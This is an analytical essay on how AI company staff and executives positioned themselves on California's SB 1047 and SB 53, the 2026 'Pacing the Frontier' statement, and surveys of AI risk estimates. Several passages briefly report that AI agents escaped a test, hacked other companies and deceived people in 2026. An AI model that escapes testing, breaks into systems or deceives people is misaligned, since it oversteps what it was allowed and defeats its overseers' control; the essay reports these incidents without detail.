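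The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

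SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. The developer would have had to publish the protocol with trade secrets and other sensitive material removed. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have required yearly compliance audits by an outside auditor from 2026 and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

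The attorney general could seek fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later ones it was 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm had happened.

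Under SB 1047, a developer could not have stopped employees from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punished them for it, even if the company had broken no law. Existing law mainly protected people who reported illegal acts, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, so it was little help to someone worried about a danger that no law yet covered.

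The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) argued in June that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. Wiener softened the bill further in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he removed a penalty for perjury and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He also changed the legal standard for developers from giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to taking "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29.

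### The companies' positions

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill. He said OpenAI supported the goal of developing frontier AI safely, but argued that biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that states hiring their own specialists would compete with the federal government for a small pool of people. Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. He thought states should stick to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

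Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to making the attorney general and a new state board responsible for catastrophic risks. But the same objection would apply to almost any state law on such risks, so Wiener could not have resolved it by redrafting the bill.

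Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, The Markup reported. Meta made much the same complaint, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. It also had a more specific objection because it releases its Llama models openly. Anyone can download and alter them, and Meta cannot take them back if someone misuses them. Critics feared that the threat of liability would discourage such releases, which many startups depend on, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

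In a letter to Wiener, Meta vice president Rob Sherman said the company shared his goals, but that the bill required developers to meet testing standards that did not yet exist (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Another Meta official, Kevin McKinley, said the bill was hard to "red line and fix".

Anthropic changed its position when the bill was amended. On July 23 its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, told the legislature that the company would not support the bill as it stood. Anthropic (2024) objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company over the quality of its safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Dempsey pointed out that Anthropic's own safety policy had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. State regulators had never built models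 like Anthropic's, and he thought they might require the wrong things. Anthropic wanted each company to write and publish its own plan, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for. On August 21, the same day as Kwon's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In Amodei's letter, Anthropic (2024) expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, though newspapers often described his letter as support.

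Anthropic also wanted the bill to give whistleblowers, including its own employees, narrower protection. In July it proposed to cover only reports of false statements or of a company breaking its own safety plan, because it feared broader rules would lead to spurious complaints and leaks of intellectual property. Amodei still called the protections "overly expansive" in August, although the company had come to lean towards the bill.

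Musk came out in favour of SB 1047 on August 26, days before the legislative session ended. In a post quoted by the journalist Andrew Tarantola, he called it a "tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill, and that he had argued for regulating AI for more than 20 years. He had recently announced a huge computing cluster for xAI, so the bill would probably have covered his own company. That makes his support more convincing than that of someone the bill would not have affected, though the bill would also have bound his rivals at OpenAI.

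### Two former employees answer OpenAI

William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy there, wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders the day after Kwon's letter. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they were "disappointed but not surprised" that OpenAI was lobbying against the bill.

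They said OpenAI had broken its own internal safety procedures, for example by releasing GPT-4 early in India. According to The Markup, Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had released the model to a few thousand users there without approval in 2022, and that SB 1047 would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The two also complained about exit agreements that had put departing employees' equity at risk unless they gave up the right to criticise OpenAI.

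The rest of their letter answered Kwon's arguments. They wrote that Congress was not going to pass meaningful regulation, and that if it ever did, federal law could override California's. OpenAI had already promised the White House and other governments most of what the bill would require, so the main change would be that outsiders could check whether it complied. They rejected the claim that developers would leave California, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. OpenAI had made similar threats over Europe's AI Act and had not left.

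OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with what it called a mischaracterization of its position. It pointed to bills in Congress that it had endorsed and repeated that frontier AI safety rules should be federal because they affect national security and competitiveness.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had the stronger argument about federal law. By Kwon's own description, the bills OpenAI had endorsed would have backed a government safety institute, given researchers more computing resources and paid for AI education. None of them would have required a company to test a model before releasing it. The pair's argument about Altman was weaker. They accused him of calling for regulation and then opposing it when a real bill appeared. But he had asked the Senate for federal licensing, so he could oppose a state law without contradicting himself, at least until 2025, when he turned against federal approval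 as well.

The two men wrote that OpenAI's complaints about the bill didn't seem to be in good faith. They had seen the company from the inside, but they were unhappy with it when they left, and neither could know why its leaders opposed the bill.

### The letter of September 9

On September 9, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, a much larger group published a statement of support. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* quotes these passages.

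The wording is cautious, with no probabilities and no mention of extinction. Little in it contradicts what the employers were saying. Kwon's letter also treated chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI as real enough for federal security agencies to manage. An OpenAI executive could have agreed with the employees' description of the danger and still refused to sign, because their letter also endorsed the bill.

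The letter had 113 signatories when it came out, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, while Axios put the number at around 120. Tech.co repeats a count by *The San Francisco Standard*, which found that 37 worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Of the other 76 or so, some were current employees of companies that did not oppose the bill, and others had left the industry's big companies, among them Saunders, Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who used to work at Google. Some signed anonymously.

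Only the 37 publicly disagreed with a current employer. Former employees no longer reported to a manager at the company, and some may have been working for a competitor. The anonymous signatures suggest that some people thought giving their names would harm them. This is modest evidence of pressure not to speak out, though some may simply have disliked publicity.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, also signed the letter, so it was not purely a rank-and-file protest. The chief executives of both companies had already said something favourable about the bill, so Olah and Keele risked little by signing. Senior people at OpenAI, Google or Meta would have contradicted their own company's lobbying by signing. This pattern could reflect either pressure or honest agreement within each company's leadership.

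Press reports gave the number of signatories but not the number of people who could have signed. The table below shows what share of the workforce the signatories would make up at different workforce sizes.

| Employer | Current employees who signed | Share of 1,000 people | Share of 2,000 people | Share of 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 19 | 1.9% | 0.95% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.5% |
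| Meta | 3 | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.1% |

Meta employed tens of thousands of people, so its three signatories are meaningful only as a share of its AI staff. Counting only technical staff would raise the other percentages too. For example, if OpenAI had 400 researchers and engineers who might have signed, 15 signatures would be just under 4%, which is still a small minority and about the same share as spoke up in the invented company described earlier.

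The rest said nothing. Some probably thought SB 1047 was a bad bill, or had never read it. Others may have supported it but worried about their careers, or doubted that a signature would change Newsom's mind. Some may never have heard about the letter before it came out. We can't assume that they all agreed with their employers, or that they all supported the bill but were afraid to say so. The 37 who signed are a minimum for how many employees of the opposing companies backed the bill, and we can't tell from that whether the true share was 2% or 60%.

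### Disagreement about a law and disagreement about danger

Anthropic changed its position on the bill without changing its view of the risk. In July the company told legislators that catastrophic abilities were likely in the near future, but refused to support the bill. In August, after the bill's text had changed, it said much the same about the danger and thought the bill was probably worth having. Its July position was therefore a poor measure of how worried it was.

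Some people shared the bill's aims but disliked its drafting. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or distribute open software, told Wiener that they supported responsible AI development but feared the bill would harm open-source work. None of them was competing to build the largest models, though Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models freely. Russell Wald, of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, thought the August amendments were more about optics than substance and did little for universities and open-source developers.

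Some of the worries about the bill's drafting were reasonable. "Reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard, but courts usually judge it against an industry's normal practice, and the AI industry had hardly any established practice. The final text also appears to contain a mistake. Read literally, it extended developers' duties to copies of their models fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would exclude the cheap modifications that anyone can make to an open model, which were a large part of the dispute.

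Other objections were much weaker. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill's perjury penalty at the time was for lying about a model's design or testing, and Wiener removed it in August. Later that month, a trade coalition still complained about "untenable liability risks" in a letter from CCIA (2024), an association of technology companies. Opponents also said the bill would crush startups, but few startups spend $100 million on computing power to train a single model.

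The best argument that the split reveals pressure is that executives and employees largely agreed about the danger and the precautions, but divided according to who would be liable for neglecting them. OpenAI and Meta said they shared the bill's goals, and much of what it required was close to what the companies had already promised to do voluntarily. The bill would have let other people enforce those promises. Executives would have carried most of that burden, since their companies would face the fines and a senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance. Employees faced none of this, so financial interest is an obvious explanation for the split. The 37 also had something to lose by contradicting their employers, so they probably meant what they signed.

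But employees had interests of their own. The bill would have protected those who reported their company to the state, which may have appealed most to employees who already distrusted the company's leaders. Employees also did not have to consider how a regulator's mistakes would affect the business. A chief executive can oppose a bill out of concern for safety if they expect a clumsy regulator to hold back careful companies while others carry on. The different duties of executives and employees would be enough to explain their disagreement, even if nobody was hiding anything.

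Each group had both an interest in and a duty to take the position it took, so the letter cannot show which motivated it. The letter is good evidence that some employees disagreed with their companies about regulation and felt strongly enough to say so. Neither side estimated the likelihood of catastrophe, so the letter is weak evidence that the employees thought it more likely than their executives did.

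### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 but did not accept OpenAI's main argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

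Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". Startups had instead complained that the bill would reach too far. Newsom also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity that left everyone less safe, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

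The governor then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener used them in a new bill, SB 53, which the legislature passed in September 2025 and later became law. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while SB 53 only requires them to disclose whether they can, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

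The companies' responses to SB 53 are therefore a useful check on what they said in 2024. A company that objected only to SB 1047's details should have found this milder bill easier to accept, while one that objected to any state regulation of frontier AI should have opposed it too.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025. Anthropic (2025) still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but said that development of powerful AI would not pause while Washington tried to agree on them. The endorsement is consistent with its earlier objections to SB 1047. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, the period Anthropic requested in July 2024, and relies on published plans instead of detailed state instructions. The law was also easy for Anthropic to support because the company was already publishing a safety policy. SB 53 lacks the liability for catastrophes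 that Anthropic had wanted in 2024 to give companies an incentive to make their plans effective.

OpenAI took a position in between. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) no longer argued that states should leave frontier safety alone, and he offered to make OpenAI one of the first companies to sign up to a "California Approach". But OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and was already working with the federal agency. On Lehane's terms, California could have regulated frontier AI without requiring much more of OpenAI. His support for the European code also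 makes OpenAI's 2024 warning that regulation could drive engineers away less credible.

Google and Meta are harder to judge. Industry groups opposed SB 53 or demanded changes to it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but a trade group's position is a compromise among its members and doesn't show what any one of them wanted. A trade association that includes both companies opposed the Illinois frontier safety bill in 2026, so the companies' lobbyists do not seem to have accepted the milder bills that followed SB 1047.

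OpenAI endorsed that Illinois bill. In 2024 Kwon had argued that frontier models must be regulated at the federal level, so either the company changed its mind or this was never its only objection to SB 1047. It had good reasons to change. Amodei was still asking for a federal law in November 2026, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into other companies' systems that July. In September 2026 the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called reports of agents hacking companies and deceiving people a "warning shot", in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Saunders and Kokotajlo had told Newsom two years earlier that California could not wait for Congress.

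## The 2026 statement that executives and staff both signed

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. The signatories ranged from recruiters to the chief executive of Anthropic, and two of the companies also endorsed the statement. In the earlier debate over SB 1047, by contrast, employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed their own companies' lobbyists.

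### What the statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is about 160 words long. It begins with the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, so society may need a way to gain time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone while its competitors carry on, and nobody has the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back an international project to create the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

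The signers did not say what these tools would be, though some suggested ideas in comments beside their names. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally, because voters and politicians can't decide how fast AI development should go without that information. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wanted rigorous measurements of risk so that nobody would slow development because of an arbitrary threshold. Governments would also need to check that every company was slowing down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites research showing that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if its operator reports enough detail. An inspector could perhaps use this to check a company's account of what its computers had been doing.

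The statement did not call for a pause or ask any company to slow down at the time. It did not give a probability of catastrophe, mention extinction, or specify who would decide to use the tools. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The title of CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) therefore overstates what the signatories asked for.

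The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies, one of several alarming security incidents that year. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports that employees published the statement with organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode. It was not purely a staff initiative, though. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), while another Axios story reported that he credited the company itself.

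### How many people signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly all the signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. A few came from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) noted. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. It had reached 1,386 by September, and Pielemeier gave the same figure in November.

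On the first evening, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated signing rates by dividing the number of signatures from each company by the number of employees LinkedIn listed for it. Mowshowitz reprinted the results. The table shows them alongside the first-day list and the 2024 letter for SB 1047.

| Company | Signed for SB 1047 in 2024 | Signed on the first day in 2026 | Anonymous in 2026 | Trask's signing rate |
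|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not an opponent of the bill | 533 | 128 (24%) | 546 of 5,567 (9.8%) |
| OpenAI | 15 | 330 | 58 (18%) | 350 of 10,473 (3.3%) |
| Google, including DeepMind | 19 | 191 | 67 (35%) | 199 of 10,219 (1.9%) |
| Meta | 3 | 62 | 11 (18%) | No estimate |

These rates are rough. LinkedIn counts profiles, so it includes people who left a company without updating their profile and misses employees without one. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which could double-count someone listed under both "Google DeepMind" and "Google". The rates also cover more than technical staff, because recruiters, account executives and lawyers signed too.

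Google's rate is the least reliable. Trask's employee count of 10,219 is far below Google's whole workforce, but the signatories include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. The rate therefore uses too many signatures to describe DeepMind and far too few employees to describe Google.

Anthropic's rate is easier to check, because the company had about 5,300 employees around the time of its share sale. On that figure, 10.3% signed, which is close to Trask's estimate. Anthropic's rate was probably higher than OpenAI's, since the two would be equal only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure.

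Even at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed and the company backed the statement, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Few of them can have held back for fear of angering their employer. Many people don't sign statements, even when they agree and it is safe to do so. If only about a tenth of employees sign a statement their company supports, we should expect far fewer to sign one in favor of a bill it is lobbying against. The 15 OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 therefore look less isolated than they would if we expected every supporter to sign.

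OpenAI's signing rate still rose a lot between 2024 and 2026. It more than doubled even if the company had only 1,000 employees in 2024, and more than quadrupled if it had 2,000.

The share of signatories who withheld their names is only loosely related to whether their company endorsed the statement. Google, which had not endorsed it, had the highest share. But Meta hadn't endorsed it either, and only 18% of its signatories withheld their names, compared with 24% at Anthropic. Some people may have been worried about reporters or online abuse rather than their managers. Meta's more nervous employees may also have decided not to sign at all, leaving signatories who were less worried about being named.

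### Senior people signed more often

At least five Anthropic co-founders signed: Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. More than half of the company's founders therefore signed, compared with about a tenth of its employees. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had signed by September.

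Most of these people direct research or safety work, so they are closer to research leads than to the executives who handle sales or investors. But Anthropic's founders had more money at stake than almost anyone else on the list. If wealth simply led people to give reassurances about risk, the founders should have been among the least likely to sign.

The organisers may have produced much of this pattern by approaching prominent people first. Mowshowitz thought they had focused on the upper ranks. They cared about famous names and put them at the top of the site. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" had signed under a real name, but said the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler. More than four-fifths of the eventual signatories had signed by the end of the first day. Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked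 Washington for a way to slow AI*, so the organisers and their contacts had some control over who saw it early.

Suppose half of the people asked to sign agree. If the organisers ask every founder but only one employee in five, 50% of founders and 10% of employees will sign, even though the two groups hold the same views. These invented numbers are not far from Anthropic's real ones.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the list stayed open after the statement made national news. Anthropic's employees almost certainly knew about it by then, yet the total from all companies grew by only about 250. Perhaps many employees thought one more name would make no difference after the first thousand, whereas a founder's name would still attract attention. Senior people may also have been more worried, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic believed, but the list is weak evidence for that.

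### The chief executives and their companies

Amodei signed, but the first-day list did not include Altman, Demis Hassabis, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. By September Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed too.

Altman supported the idea but did not sign the statement. The day after it was published, he told reporters that OpenAI had discussed the need to pace AI development with the White House as models improve. According to Axios, he wanted governments rather than any one company to hold the tools and make the decisions. In September he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

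On the day his chief scientist, Zhao, signed the statement, Zuckerberg said that discussion at rival companies was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and told *The New York Times* that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web. In a comment beside his signature, Zhao predicted "unprecedented social and safety risks". Their disagreement is the clearest public split within a company over the statement.

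Hassabis, Pichai and Musk do not appear to have commented directly on the statement. Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release, at first voluntarily and perhaps later under binding rules. His proposal was more definite than anything in the statement, so if he chose not to sign, it was not obviously because the statement went too far. Mowshowitz found nobody from xAI on the list of signatories, even though Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive.

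According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies after it went online. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition and that its own research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need. OpenAI was slightly more reserved, saying it believed that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

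OpenAI had also just supported a letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had organised in favour of open models. Governments could not easily recall such models during a slowdown. The two positions are compatible if the most dangerous models stay closed, but neither letter specified which models those were.

Press reports did not mention a similar endorsement from Google or Meta. The 253 people from those companies who signed on the first day are therefore the closest match to the 37 who had defied their employers over SB 1047, though neither company was campaigning against the statement. Some were openly critical, including Swante Scholz of Google, who wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Others were more careful, including Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, who listed discrimination, weapons and loss of control among AI's dangers but added that the company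 was not accountable for these opinions.

### The dispute over the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, thought the statement was progress but "softpedaling". Mowshowitz quoted his criticism almost clause by clause and replied to it. Both men think AI could well kill everyone, but they disagreed about candour and tactics.

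The statement begins with the claim that AI could create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares considered this a strange way to describe a dispute between experts who see a 2% to 20% chance that AI will destroy civilisation and others who put the chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was the weakest and wished it had been stronger.

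Soares also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was chosen to mean different things to different people. A senator might think of AI agents hacking a company, while a signatory might mean machines that escape human control and eventually replace us. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people support the request without agreeing on how bad things might get.

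They also disagreed about "security measures" and "oversight". Soares argued that neither would do much good once AI began rapidly improving itself, and that mentioning them made the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. Mowshowitz thought both would help somewhat, and that the signatories had not claimed they would be enough.

Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but believed the organisers would have lost a lot of signatures by using the word "stop". Soares called "pace" a weasel word, while Mowshowitz thought it was an excellent choice. He believed the organisers had made the best available trade-off, because any stronger wording would have lost them important signatories.

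Mowshowitz can't know this, because nobody tested a stronger version. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence gives him some support, since very few of the companies' employees and none of their leaders signed it. But that ban would have taken effect at once, while Soares asks only for an option to stop later. The organisers might have lost far fewer people by using his sentence than by calling for a ban.

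Soares guessed that the companies' communications teams had fought hard over the wording, and Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the text makes this more plausible. The remark also suggests another way for pressure to affect what insiders say, since a person can sincerely sign a joint statement after someone else has removed the sentences that would embarrass their employer.

The signers disagreed more than the final wording suggests, as their comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt to slow down could do more harm than good. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance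 of extinction within ten years above 10%, signed the same text, as did Jacob Coxon, who later resigned from the company. We can't infer from the signatures alone whether executives and staff agreed about the risk.

The more alarming comments came mostly from staff. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager on Anthropic's operations staff, called building systems smarter than people without international controls "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Senior signatories tended to write more cautiously. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, referred to a "possible need" for coordination, and Song said deliberate pacing might never be necessary. But only 70 people commented on the first day, about 6% of those who signed, and some staff were as cautious as any executive. Senior people also know that reporters may treat their words as the company's, even though the site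 describes every comment as personal.

### Why the companies accepted this text

*Pacing the Frontier* did not require companies to do anything, whereas SB 1047 would have made them pay for audits, risk fines and answer to California's attorney general. It asked for tools that others would help develop and that governments might never use. A company could endorse it without changing a product or delaying a model, and could still oppose any particular rule that resulted.

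The statement also addressed the problem of being the first to slow down. In a simple example, two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 1 because the world is more dangerous. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed down. A rule that binds both companies solves the problem, and an executive can sincerely want such a rule while refusing to slow down alone.

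Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized the statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." That is more true of Amodei than of most signatories, and OpenAI's pause after the July incident showed that a company can at least slow some of its work on its own. But a short pause does a company much less harm than falling permanently behind. The companies also had a legal reason to involve the government. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, pointed out that antitrust law makes coordination harder because it restricts agreements between competitors.

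The promise of equal treatment is only a partial explanation, because SB 1047 would also have applied to every large developer doing business in California, including OpenAI's main American rivals. The bill would have done little about Chinese companies that stayed out of the state, whereas an international agreement might cover them. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signatories shared this worry, which is why they asked for an international effort.

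The statement was also consistent with OpenAI's earlier objections to SB 1047. In 2024 Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety, and the statement was addressed to that government. OpenAI's executives could therefore have opposed SB 1047 and supported *Pacing the Frontier* without changing their minds about the danger or the proper role of the states.

The earlier statements fit this explanation well. Many executives signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, which required nothing of them, and mostly stayed away from the more demanding texts of 2024 and 2025. Several signed again in 2026, when the statement required nothing of them immediately. They could have done so without becoming more worried since 2023.

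But the fact that signing required little of people can't easily explain why so many staff signed. The 2023 statement required little too, and the technology had changed a great deal since then. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said models were doing more of the work of building their successors every month. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google and still found the recent pace "a shock". Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find. We would expect comments like these from people whose beliefs had changed because of what they saw at work. Still, people who leave comments are not a random sample, and employees also had less to fear from signing once their own leaders had done so.

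A reader of Mowshowitz's post compared the statement to the letter in which OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return as chief executive. That letter worked because it put pressure on the company's board. *Pacing the Frontier* put pressure on Washington instead, so managers had little reason to resist it.

The companies' actions when safety required a greater sacrifice are better evidence of their beliefs. OpenAI delayed a model after the July incident, and both it and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill on frontier AI. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. The July incident had probably made the leaders of OpenAI, at least, more worried. There is less reason to think that leaders at Google and Meta had changed their beliefs. Senior scientists there signed the statement, but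 the companies' trade association opposed the Illinois bill.

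## Surveys of AI researchers and company employees

About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so the signatures are little evidence of how worried most of the staff are. A survey can reach people who would never sign a letter or call a reporter. Anonymity lets them answer more freely, and a representative sample keeps the most outspoken from dominating the results. Many surveys of AI researchers have offered some anonymity, but a representative sample of a frontier company's staff is much harder to get.

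### Surveys before 2025

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them (38%) replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20%. He also asked about the same loss resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, and the median answer was 30%.

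Neither figure is an estimate of the probability of extinction. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible. The respondent would have given a lower number if the questions had covered only disasters.

Only 27 respondents to Bensinger's survey gave an affiliation. Some named OpenAI, but nobody named DeepMind, although Bensinger had asked someone there to pass the survey on. The OpenAI group was too small to represent the company even then, and the company has changed a lot since.

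The survey is more useful as a check on impressions. Bensinger, who worked in the field, had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent loss much like the one in the first question. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, only 11 (58%) did.

A reader who collected such estimates noticed that the survey's answers were higher than most of the others, many of which came from individuals publishing under their own names. People may lower their public estimates to avoid seeming odd. Another reader admitted to unintentionally doing something similar in conversation when estimating how soon very powerful AI would arrive. If this is common, embarrassment can lower estimates even when no money is involved. But the comparison is weak because the other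 estimates were answers to different questions.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed far more people in autumn 2023, receiving responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second number should not be higher. A five-point difference between two groups may therefore come only from the wording of a question.

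The AI Impacts surveys cover people who publish at these venues, including students, professors and engineers from many kinds of business, so their medians do not represent the views of frontier company staff. Splitting respondents into industry and academia would help only a little, because industry would include both a bank's fraud-detection team and OpenAI's alignment researchers.

Some researchers also suspect that the survey's funding influenced its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of a movement that has campaigned on AI's existential risks. Asking about extinction does prompt respondents to think about it, but the funding doesn't make their answers false.

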